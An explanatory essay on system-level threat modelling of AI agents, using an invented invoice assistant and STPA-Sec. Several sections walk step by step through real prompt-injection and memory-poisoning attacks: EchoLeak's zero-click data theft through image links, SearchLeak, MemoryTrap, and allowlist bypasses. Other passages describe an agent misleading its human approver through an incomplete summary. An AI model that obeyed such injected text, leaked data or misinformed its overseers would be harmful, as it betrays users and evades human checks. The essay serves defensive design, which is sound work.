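# Top-down threat modelling of AI-enabled systems, from the whole system to its components

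## What does it mean to model threats from the whole system down?

Threat modelling is a structured search for ways an attacker could harm a system, done early enough that the designers can still change the design. It developed in computer security during the 1990s. Threat modellers describe the system, look for what could go wrong, and decide what to do about each problem they find. An AI-enabled system combines one or more AI models with ordinary software, data, tools and people. Threat modellers have more to look for in such a system, and it matters more whether they start with the parts (the model, the training data, a tool) or with the whole system and what it must never do.

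Many practitioners organise the work by asking what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. The wording of these four questions developed between 2006 and 2014, according to Shostack's *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of principles that fifteen practitioners published in 2020, changes the last question to whether the team did a good enough job. GDS's *Threat modelling*, guidance from the UK Government Digital Service, uses the manifesto's version and recommends the design phase as the best time to start.

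The first question yields a picture of the system, often a data-flow diagram showing processes, data stores, outside parties and the data moving between them. The second yields a list of threats. For the third, Shostack deliberately avoids asking how to fix each problem, because a team may reasonably accept a risk, pass it to someone else, or drop the feature that causes it. The fourth covers whether the exercise worked and whether it was worth the time. Shostack argues for doing all this early because a team that finds a flaw late has fewer options and more arguments about them.

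### The invoice assistant

An invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A company receives its suppliers' invoices by email and has built an assistant to process them. The assistant has six parts:

1. Mail intake, which receives the emails and extracts the invoices.
2. A document store, which the assistant can search for earlier invoices and related papers.
3. An agent, meaning an AI model that can take actions through tools as well as produce text. This one is a language model, and the company bought it from a vendor.
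4. A supplier database with names and bank details, which the agent can edit.
5. A payment tool, which sends the money.
6. A human approver, who reads the agent's summary and then approves or refuses the payment.

When an invoice arrives, the agent reads it, searches the document store for relevant documents, and checks the supplier database, updating it if something has changed. It then writes a summary for the approver. If the approver agrees, the payment tool pays the invoice, which goes into the document store, where the agent may find it the next time that supplier sends one. It will matter that the approver judges the invoice through the agent's summary, and that every approved invoice becomes evidence for later ones.

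### Threats, assets and boundaries

Security writers do not always use their terms for what can go wrong consistently. Burnap (2021), in *Risk Management & Governance Knowledge Area*, a chapter of the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), calls a vulnerability something open to attack or misuse that could lead to an undesirable outcome. A threat is a person, event or action capable of exploiting it. If the agent sometimes obeys instructions it finds inside an invoice, that is a vulnerability, and the fraudster who sends such an invoice is the threat. The Threat Modeling Manifesto uses "threats" more loosely, for anything a team finds during the exercise. The difference matters little, and Shostack would rather teams spent their time on what can go wrong than on what counts as a threat.

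An asset is anything the owner wants to protect or an attacker wants to control, such as the company's money, the supplier records or the model. A loss is an outcome the owners or users find unacceptable, such as paying a criminal.

A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees. A University of Wisconsin overview includes finding these boundaries under the first of the four questions, along with listing the users, the active components and the data. In the invoice assistant, the obvious boundary is between the outside world and mail intake. There is a less obvious one between the document store and the agent, because suppliers wrote much of what is in the store, even though it sits inside the company's network.

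An attack path is the sequence of steps an attacker takes to reach a harmful result, often through several components. A single vulnerability may be only one of those steps.

To turn these into a risk, Burnap adds likelihood and impact. Impact depends on whether one considers a component or the whole system. In Burnap's factory example, the impact of an attack at the component level is that a production part fails, while at the system level it is that a new product is late.

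### What changes when part of the system has learned its behaviour

In ordinary software, a developer writes the rules. The company's payment tool might refuse any payment above a fixed sum without a second signature, and a reviewer can read that rule and test it. The agent, by contrast, decides whether an invoice looks genuine by a rule that nobody wrote. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Intel, distinguishes rules that people encode from rules that an algorithm infers from large amounts of data. Developers shape inferred rules indirectly, by changing the data, the training process or the tests that the model has to pass, and an attacker can use the same routes.

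An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine instead stresses that the same request can produce different answers on different runs, so a defender can offer only statistical assurances. This makes testing difficult, but the learned rules seem to be the deeper problem, because a model set to give the same answer to the same request every time would still follow rules that no one wrote down.

Four kinds of attack on AI come up repeatedly.

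Poisoning means adding or changing data so that a model that trains on it or retrieves it behaves as the attacker wants. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that someone who can change the training data at will can influence the resulting model but not set its behaviour directly. An attacker could try to poison the invoice assistant through the vendor's training data, which the company probably cannot inspect, or through the document store, which any supplier can add to by getting an invoice approved.

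An adversarial input is one that an attacker crafts to make a model give a wrong answer, without changing the model or its data. This attack, also called evasion, exploits quirks in the rules the model has learned, or features it wrongly associates with an answer. For example, marks too faint for a person to notice might make a model misread the amount on a scanned invoice. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count jailbreaks, which bypass a model's restrictions, as the same kind of attack.

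Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an attacker could use white text on a white page to tell the agent that the supplier has changed banks. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Infosecurity Magazine compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data apart, but the magazine doubts that language models will ever have a complete remedy, since they are meant to follow natural language. An attacker who can alter a tool's description can also insert instructions there.

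Model theft means obtaining a model, or a close approximation of it, without permission. The attacker may copy the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced) or reconstruct its behaviour from its answers. Theft of the vendor's model becomes the invoice company's problem too if the thief uses the copy to test fraudulent invoices in private.

### Starting from the parts or from the whole

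The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, distinguishes two ways to look for what can go wrong. Component-driven analysis (also called bottom-up or component-first) considers the threats and vulnerabilities that each part faces. System-driven analysis (also called top-down) treats the system as a whole. According to Burnap, the analyst must first define a higher-level purpose, then work out the sub-systems and how the parts interact. Burnap counts data and staff as components, along with hardware and software, so both kinds of analysis can cover people.

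A component-first analyst looking at the supplier database would list who can write to it, find that only finance staff and the agent can, and check that both log in properly. A top-down analyst would start from a rule such as "the company must not send money to an account that does not belong to a supplier it owes" and ask how that rule could be broken. This analyst would also examine the database, but as the record that the payment tool relies on and the agent can change.

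The NCSC has published guidelines on which method suits which problem. The first two columns below are paraphrased from Burnap's account of the guidelines as they stood in 2019, and the last column shows how they apply to the invented company.

| Problem | Suggested method | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to an individual technical component | Component-driven | Could an outsider log in to the payment tool? |
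| A less complex system whose connections people understand well | Component-driven | Mail intake on its own, receiving emails and extracting files |
| A system whose physical function the stakeholders have already agreed | Component-driven | The payment tool, once finance has settled what it does |
| Breaches that emerge from the complex interaction of many parts | System-driven | A false invoice passes each check and still gets paid |
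| Security requirements needed before the exact design is fixed | System-driven | Should the agent be able to edit bank details at all? |
| Differing views (safety, security, legal) of what the system should and should not do | System-driven | Finance wants speed, while the auditors want two people behind every change of account |
| Breaches that nobody can trace to a single point of failure | System-driven | Money went astray, though every part worked as its maker intended |

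The case for the system-driven rows is that some properties of a complex system arise only from interactions between its components. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) holds that splitting such a system into components is therefore not a practical way to understand its failures. STPA is a safety technique from industries such as aviation and rail, and its security version, STPA-Sec, works from losses to the scenarios that cause them. Burnap lists STPA-Sec as system-driven. The component-driven methods on Burnap's list include STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, and attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps.

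Burnap expects starting from the whole system to take more resources, since somebody has to identify the dependencies and talk to the people who understand each sub-system. Burnap considers it necessary only where complexity actually exists, and gives a simple office IT set-up as an example that does not need it. Shostack worries that analysts who fear missing threats that arise from the combination of parts may take in ever larger views of the system. The team doing the work has less influence over these larger views, so a smaller share of its findings is actionable. Shostack would have each team examine the part it is currently changing, and hopes that teams will collaborate to find the threats to the whole. The Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends iterations that each cover a manageable portion of the system, but also warns against losing sight of the big picture, because parts may depend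 on one another.

The invoice assistant has only six parts, but it is complex because the agent edits the records the company uses to make payments, the approver relies on the agent's account of the invoice, and approved invoices influence later decisions. A larger system with one-way connections could be easier to analyse from the bottom up.

The NCSC revised its guidance on 26 June 2023 and said that the need for both top-down and bottom-up perspectives had not changed. According to JD Supra's *UK NCSC revises risk management guidance*, the new toolbox includes both approaches. The revision also added a basic method for beginners, which UKAuthority's *NCSC updates cyber risk management guidance* describes as similar to the bottom-up approaches and unsuitable for complex scenarios.

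### Purpose at the top, machinery at the bottom

Burnap uses a diagram from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen to explain why the two approaches complement each other rather than compete. In a 1983 paper on human performance, Rasmussen drew on recordings of people thinking aloud while they maintained computers and controlled process plants. These people described the same equipment at several levels of abstraction, which Rasmussen arranged in a five-level hierarchy.

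| Level | In a process plant | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Objectives of the system | Pay suppliers what the company owes them, and pay nobody else |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy and information | Money leaves only against a genuine debt |
| Generalised functions | Standard processes, such as heat transfer and control loops | Reading, searching, recording, approving, paying |
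| Physical functions | Electrical, mechanical and chemical processes in the equipment | The particular language model, database and payment software |
| Physical form | Appearance, materials and locations | Program files, the model's parameters, the servers that hold them |

The lower rows of the last column follow *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (Lorin, 2022), which applies the scheme to software. Lorin, an engineer working on a system that releases new versions of programs, places specific database and queue products under physical functions, and source code and its deployment under physical form. Lorin observes that nobody cares how the database works until something goes wrong with a part of the system that involves it.

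Rasmussen argues that going up a level leaves out detail but also adds information about the principles by which the elements below work together, and that in a man-made system those principles come from its purpose. A purpose can be physically realised in many ways, and one piece of equipment can serve many purposes, so nobody can recover the purpose from a parts list alone. For example, a complete description of the payment tool would not reveal which payments are wrong.

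Rasmussen likewise argues that an event counts as a fault only by reference to some intended state or function. The reasons for proper function therefore run from the top down, while the causes of malfunction run from the bottom up. People diagnosing a fault reason down from the purpose to establish what should be happening, and up from the physical causes to explain what is actually happening. Burnap applies this to security, placing the goals and the states that the system must not enter at the top, and component assessments of real hardware, software, data and staff lower down. Burnap warns that teams that leave out these forbidden states end up adding security to a system already in use.

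The argument explains persuasively why each direction supplies something the other lacks, but it is not evidence that an analyst who uses both will find more attacks. Rasmussen was studying how people cope with faults, and faults, unlike attackers, don't look for the weakest route. The hierarchy is also disputed in its original field, where *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* uses power-plant examples to identify methodological and conceptual problems in it. That paper describes the hierarchy as combining two relations, of means to ends and of parts to wholes, and the security version combines them too. A top-down analysis needs both, because "the agent is part of the assistant" and "the agent is there to help pay suppliers" are different statements.

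### Another meaning of "top-down"

In the Intel paper, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use "top-down" in a different sense, to mean analysis that starts from a known attack. The defender takes an attack from a catalogue such as ATLAS, in which the US non-profit MITRE describes the steps attackers take against AI systems. For each step, the defender looks for a vulnerability in the product that would make it possible. If every step is possible, the attack is in scope. "Attack-first analysis" is a better name for this because it reserves "top-down" for the NCSC's sense.

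The two approaches can converge, but they start from different knowledge. For the invoice assistant, an attack-first analyst might pick indirect prompt injection from the catalogue and check whether an outsider's text can reach the agent, whether the agent might obey it, and whether obeying would do any damage. A top-down analyst starts with the payment that must not happen and doesn't need a named attack. The top-down analyst therefore has a reason to examine a loss caused by an approver trusting a summary that was careless rather than malicious, while the attack-first analyst may not.

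The difference matters for reading the Intel paper, in which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue for an asset-centric approach, which works from the components up. Their main complaints about "top-down" frameworks are that the defender has to analyse the product afresh for each new attack and has to see into every environment where somebody builds or runs the AI. The first complaint applies to analysis that starts from attacks. A company that starts from its losses does not have to start again whenever someone adds an entry to a catalogue of attacks, although a new technique may still show that a path it had dismissed is open. The second complaint also applies to the NCSC's kind of top-down analysis. An analyst who traces a wrongful payment back through the invoice assistant will eventually reach the vendor's model and be unable to inspect how the vendor trained it.

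## Which attacks on AI systems run through several parts at once?

An attack on the invoice assistant could begin with a line in an email and pass through the agent, the supplier database and the approver before ending in a fraudulent payment. An analyst who examines those parts one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Microsoft's 2026 guidance on threat modelling, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, says that many teams see more failures where one part hands over to another than at the most obvious boundaries. Microsoft gives no figures for this, but several documented attacks fit the description.

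Microsoft explains that older threat models assumed known code paths and predictable outputs. Because a generative model's answers vary, the analyst has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare, severe failures. Developers also optimise models to be helpful and compliant, which makes prompt injection easier. An agent with tools and memory can also start work in other software and carry a mistake forward without anyone stepping in.

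Microsoft's guidance recommends starting from assets instead of attacks, which comes close to starting from losses, although it sounds like a component-first method. The listed assets include users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions, which no single component contains. Microsoft also wants teams to decide early which actions the system must never take.

Microsoft also advises against ranking risks by multiplying likelihood and impact. A failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. Microsoft therefore ranks risks by impact and uses likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. A company that processes a few hundred invoices a week has less reason to leave likelihood out of its ranking. Microsoft exaggerates the contrast with older practice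 when it says traditional threat modelling assumes that a team can remove every risk. Shostack's third question explicitly allows a team to accept some.

### Five kinds of path

The simplest attack path runs from outside text, through the model, to a channel that leads out of the company. Suppose the payment tool lets the agent write the short reference sent with each payment. A supplier who is owed ten pounds could hide instructions in the invoice that get the agent to put a competitor's prices in the reference. The attack uses only functions and access that the system needs for normal work. Mail intake has to accept documents from outsiders, the agent needs earlier invoices to check new ones, and the payment tool still sends the right sum to the right account. Someone testing the payment tool would probably look for wrong payments and overlook that it can send messages.

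Stored memory lets an attacker plant false information long before it causes harm. For example, in March an attacker posing as a supplier sends a notice of new bank details, and the agent updates the supplier database. In June, the real supplier sends a large invoice and the company pays the attacker. Anyone investigating in June would find a genuine invoice, an approver who checked it properly and a payment tool that used the account on record.

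Companies already try to plant memories of this kind. Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that aimed to influence an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves, which placed the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opened the reader's own assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

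A model's output can also return to it as evidence. If the agent accepts an inflated price and the approver lets it through, the invoice goes into the document store. The next time that supplier charges the same price, the agent finds a precedent. The store correctly returns an approved document and the agent reasonably compares the new invoice with it, but each round makes the false price look better supported. If a model is later trained on the approved invoices, the error moves into its parameters and can't be deleted the way a record can. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, the programmer Simon Willison relays an OpenAI report of a related failure with no outside attacker, in which models in training wrote instructions to themselves into summaries of their earlier work.

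Other attacks use an ordinary flaw in software or hardware to reach something the model depends on. For example, a bug in the program that opens attachments might let an attacker run commands on the mail server. If that server can write to the file holding the agent's standing instructions, the attacker can add a name to the list of suppliers that need no further checks. The mail team may rate the bug as moderate because no money passes through its server. That rating is correct for the mail server, but it doesn't cover the impact on the whole system, which Burnap distinguishes from the impact on a component. The team responsible for the agent may test it thoroughly with the original instructions and find nothing. A hardware fault that let one program alter another's memory could have a similar effect if that memory held the model's parameters.

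The last kind of path ends with a person. A manipulated agent could omit from its summary that the bank account is new, and the approver would then make a reasonable decision based on misleading information. Testing the approver with accurate summaries would not reveal this, nor would testing the agent on ordinary invoices. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example in which a finance chief clicks a button that plants a recommendation in an AI assistant. Weeks later, having forgotten the click, the finance chief follows the assistant's advice and commits millions to a cloud provider.

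People also miss dangers that are in plain view. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Those testers could read the command itself, whereas the invoice company's approver reads an account written by the agent, which may have been manipulated.

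### EchoLeak, part by part

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that one email to an employee was enough to extract private data from a company using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can send its employees email, which Copilot searches. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

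The attacker sends the employee an email containing instructions for the model, and nobody needs to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information it has been given, and puts it into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser displays the answer, it tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't click on anything.

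| Part | What should have limited the attack | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Copilot retrieves only material relevant to the question | The long email covered many workplace topics, so it matched many questions |
| Injection classifier | It blocks text that looks like instructions to an AI | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Language model | It should use documents to answer the employee | It treated text in a document as a request |
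| Link filter | It removes links to outside sites from the answer | It missed a less common way of writing links and images |
| Browser | It loads images only from approved domains | The list of approved domains included Microsoft Teams |
| Teams service | It fetches web content on behalf of users | It fetched the attacker's address, with the data inside |
| Source references | Copilot names the documents behind an answer | The email asked its recipient not to mention it |

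Most of these parts look acceptable alone. An email asking someone to compile information is ordinary office mail, and Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult to recognise as an attack. Teams has to fetch web content to show previews, and it is sensible for a browser to accept images from Microsoft's own services. The link filter, however, had a gap that a careful test of that component alone could have found, and closing it would have stopped this version of the attack. The researchers had also found a route through SharePoint, another approved Microsoft service, but it required the employee to accept an invitation, so they kept looking until they found Teams. An attacker can likewise look for another route when a defender closes one gap.

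Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. The public record, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 7.5. More than half of the difference comes from the scope rating, which records whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft judged that it did, but the national database's rating treats the damage as contained. The record lists no known exploitation, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers.

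Ravia calls the central failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs a language model (LLM) to trusted data without the user's explicit consent. This suggests a system-wide rule on which documents may be used together. In *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, Reddy and Gujral (2025) propose that Copilot should answer from internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones. They argue that the system's design prevents the attack if emails from unknown senders never contribute to answers about internal projects. No single part could enforce this, because the retrieval software can identify a document's source but does not control how the model uses it, and the link filter receives a finished answer with no record of which documents influenced it.

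The rule makes the assistant less useful, since an assistant that ignores outside email cannot easily tell an employee what a customer wrote. Reddy and Gujral are also less confident about the rule in their table of defences, where they mark it as failing against the final automatic leak. They worked from public information and ran no experiments, so they tested neither assessment.

Another rule would be that nothing in the model's answer may trigger a request that sends company data to an outside server. Microsoft (2025) describes a similar strategy, which distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as a classifier that catches most injections, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack cannot work. Microsoft expects some injections to get through and tries to design its systems so that these injections do no harm, partly by blocking known methods of extracting data.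 When someone reports such a method, Microsoft also looks for variants.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another chain of weaknesses in Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft did not find this one itself but has since fixed it. An employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a prompt, which made Copilot search the employee's mail. A filter disabled images in the answer only after the answer was complete, by which time the browser had already requested one. The request went to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was an approved domain, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address. Varonis notes that each weakness might have seemed manageable alone and that the attack needed all of them.

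The rule about outgoing requests would have stopped both attacks, but the rule about internal sources would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the prompt reached Copilot as if the employee had typed it.

Lists of approved domains have failed elsewhere too, as Willison documents. Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers bought it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own service, so an attacker could collect a victim's files by having the agent upload them there with the attacker's account key. These attacks depended on whether someone else could acquire or use an approved domain. That is harder to see from the list than whether each domain belongs to a trustworthy organisation, which a reviewer will naturally check.

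### MemoryTrap

A case that became public in 2026 combines an ordinary software weakness, stored memory and a person who relies on the model. Researchers at Cisco found a way to change the memory of Claude Code so that it gave bad advice in later sessions. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by one of the Cisco researchers, calls the vulnerability MemoryTrap.

The attack began when a user asked Claude Code to set up a software project that someone else had written. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed. Package installers can run scripts for legitimate setup, and attackers are known to exploit this. Here, the script overwrote the files in which Claude Code kept its notes about the user's projects. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of those files into its system prompt, the instructions that shape a model's behaviour,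 so the attacker's text carried the same authority as the user's own preferences. The script also changed other settings so that the effect survived a restart and the user could not simply turn memory off.

Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every response with a set phrase, and the agent complied each time. They then planted false security practices and asked where to store a secret key. The agent recommended putting it directly in the source code, offered to set up the files and gave no warning. This shows that the attack path can work, but the researchers did not measure how often it would work or how many programmers would follow the advice.

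Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the machine's user, and any script running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position is defensible for each part separately, since package installers run scripts by design, users may edit their own memory files, and an agent ought to respect its user's preferences. But together these choices allow a stranger's package to give the model instructions that carry the user's authority. Anthropic did remove user memories from Claude Code's system prompt as of version 2.1.50. A script can still write to the memory files, but the model gives their contents less weight.

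Cisco's demonstration took place on one user's machine. *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Help Net Security's interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, describes how one poisoned item of memory can also spread to other users and to subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that a system is at risk of data theft when it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate externally. An attacker can trick such a system into finding the data and sending it out. Willison lists Microsoft 365 Copilot among the many products in which researchers had found this problem.

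A system can have this combination even when none of its tools does. Suppose a company tests three tools separately. Its mail reader takes in text from strangers but cannot reach secrets or send data. Its database reader can reach secrets but takes in no outside text. Its web tool can send data but has no sensitive data to send. All three pass. If someone then connects them to the same agent, that agent is open to the attack, even though each test result is still correct. Willison is particularly concerned about people who combine tools from different makers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, because no maker can protect them from the combination.

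The properties can also be hard to see. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own. A list of its tools might therefore have suggested that it could not communicate externally, but in EchoLeak the browser and the Teams service provided a way to do so.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties in a single session:

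- A: it processes input that an untrustworthy person may have written.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three in one session must not act autonomously and needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an invented email assistant. Its designers could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, remove B by keeping it in a test environment with no real data, or restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

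Property C is broader than anything in the trifecta. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomes the change because the trifecta covers only data theft. The broader scope matters for the invoice assistant because an attacker can make it pay the wrong account without learning any secrets.

Willison later objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C as safe. If an agent with no private data reads public comments and edits a public website, a commenter might still get it to publish something harmful. Meta warns that satisfying the rule is not enough. A user may approve a request without reading it, and the rule does not address mistakes an agent makes when no one is attacking it.

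The order of events also matters. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet without access to sensitive systems, then gain that access once it has permanently lost the ability to communicate. The same tools could be dangerous if used in a different order, so even a complete list of parts and their permissions would not show whether an agent satisfies the rule.

### Agents that need all three

Many useful agents need all three properties. The invoice assistant needs them all, and the email assistant is most useful when it can read strangers' messages, consult its owner's past mail and send replies. Meta acknowledges that the rule will suit some popular uses poorly, such as background work where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

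Human approval is Meta's main safeguard for such agents, but Anthropic's test suggests that it is weak when people have to approve many actions. It is also incomplete in the invoice assistant, because the agent updates the supplier database before it writes the summary. The approver therefore agrees to the payment but not to the change that determines where the money goes.

Developers can also restrict the outgoing channel. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. Injected instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison approves of the mode because it does not depend on an AI's judgement. He considers the outgoing channel the easiest of the three properties to restrict without making a system much less useful. OpenAI's security chief says the mode takes away some functions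 and so is not meant for everyone.

Fixed restrictions can have gaps too. Willison describes a gap in the limits on Claude's web access. Claude could open only addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a website whose links let Claude spell out a user's name one letter at a time, so the sequence of pages it visited revealed the name. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetches.

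Another reply is to accept all three properties and limit the damage. Sophos, a security company, discusses sandboxing, which means running an agent's tools in an isolated environment so that a compromised agent has access to less. Sophos cites documentation for the agent OpenClaw, according to which OpenClaw's sandbox is not a perfect security boundary. Isolation would do little to stop the assistant from paying a fraudulent invoice, because the assistant has to be able to make payments.

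Anthropic replies that models and automatic checks are now good enough to handle the combination. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans, replacing constant requests for human approval with automatic checks. It reports that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test with human reviewers, and that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded in an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking instructions tell the agent to run a malicious package. There is reason for caution, because less than a year earlier, as Willison reported, researchers had broken 12 published defences, most of which were originally claimed to have near-zero attack success rates.

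If Anthropic's results hold up, they weaken the case for forbidding the combination in Claude Code. They are much less informative about an invoice assistant with a different model and different tools, so the invoice company would have to test its own configuration. The company could also restrict one property without removing it. For example, the payment tool could block payments to any account that the agent has added or changed until someone in finance has confirmed the details by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. An attacker who had taken control of the agent would then have to deceive the finance department as well.

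## How can an analyst start from a loss and arrive at an attack on the model?

An analyst can use STPA-Sec to get from a loss to an attack in four steps. The analyst lists the losses and the system states that could lead to them, draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom, and works out when each command would be dangerous. The analyst considers attackers only in the last step, which is to look for ways a dangerous command could come about.

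The method comes from the study of accidents. According to the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2022), Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of how accidents happen, for the safety community. Analysts use STPA to apply the theory before an accident happens. William Young, a US Air Force officer, brought STPA into security. In *Cyber mission assurance using STPA*, Young (2012) argued that existing practice stopped at the tactical level and ignored properties that emerge from the whole system. Young and Leveson presented STPA-Sec the following year.

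*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) assumes that losses come from inadequate control over how parts interact, as well as from parts that break. In one of its examples, a rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on Washington State's ferries move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing, even though no part of any car had failed. The disabled cars held up the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

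Leveson and Thomas accept that engineers can study parts separately if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them. The invoice assistant breaks at least the last two conditions. The agent behaves differently depending on what the document store returns, and the invoices it helps to process go back into that store.

### Losses and hazards

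To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas list everyone with a stake in the system, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The invoice company values its money. Its suppliers want it to keep their prices and bank details private, and they want their money on time. That gives three losses:

- L-1: The company pays money to the wrong party.
- L-2: Supplier data reaches someone who should not have it.
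- L-3: Suppliers do not receive money that the company owes them.

A team thinking about fraud would probably come up with the first two. The third comes from counting suppliers as stakeholders.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. The distinction keeps attention on what the designers can control. In Leveson and Thomas's example, the engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. The invoice company cannot control whether a bank notices a suspicious transfer, but it can control which transfers it sends. Its hazards, with the losses each could cause, are:

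- H-1: A payment is ready to leave that does not match a genuine debt in payee, account or amount (L-1, L-3).
- H-2: Supplier data is within reach of someone with no right to it (L-2).
- H-3: A genuine invoice is close to its due date and no payment is on its way (L-3).

The analyst can invert a hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. Inverting H-1 gives the constraint that every outgoing payment must match a genuine debt. A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if prevention fails, such as requiring someone to detect a false payment in time to stop it.

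A learned model changes this step less than the others. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep components and causes out of the list of hazards, so "the agent obeys an injected instruction" does not belong there. A team that listed it might look only for injected instructions and overlook a forged letter, which can mislead the agent without giving it instructions.

Some hazards do apply particularly to AI. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent working inside an AI developer. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use. The invoice company could reach this state without changing anything itself if the vendor replaced the agent's model with a more capable one, so it would be sensible to repeat the analysis whenever that happens.

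### The control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which each controller sends commands to something below it and receives feedback about the result. The diagram shows who has authority over what, which may look nothing like the physical wiring, and it does not assume that commands are obeyed. Every controller has a control algorithm for choosing commands and a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls.

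A wrong picture of the system's state can cause a loss even if every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander relied on sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

In the invoice assistant, the agent queues each payment in the payment tool. The tool holds the payment until the approver approves it, then looks up the account in the supplier database and sends the money.

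| Command | What has to be true for it to be safe | Where the controller gets its picture |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changes bank details | The supplier has moved banks | Invoices and documents, many of which outsiders wrote |
| Agent queues payment | The company owes this sum | The invoice, the document store and the supplier database |
| Agent requests approval | The payment is ready and the summary is complete | The agent's own earlier steps |
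| Approver approves | The sum and the account are right | The agent's summary |

Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the structure can itself expose flaws, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose safely. Here, the agent can learn who owns an account only from the person asking for the money. The approver supervises the agent but sees only what the agent reports. The structure also lacks a path for suppliers' questions to reach the approver. A supplier who emails to ask about a late payment will reach mail intake, which looks for invoices, so the approver may never hear about it.

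A request for approval is strictly feedback, because the agent has no authority over the approver, but the table includes it because a missing or misleading request is dangerous. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference, since the analyst examines faulty feedback in the fourth step anyway. Other choices could matter more. Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts working from the same sources to draw different structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which at least record each judgement so that others can challenge it.

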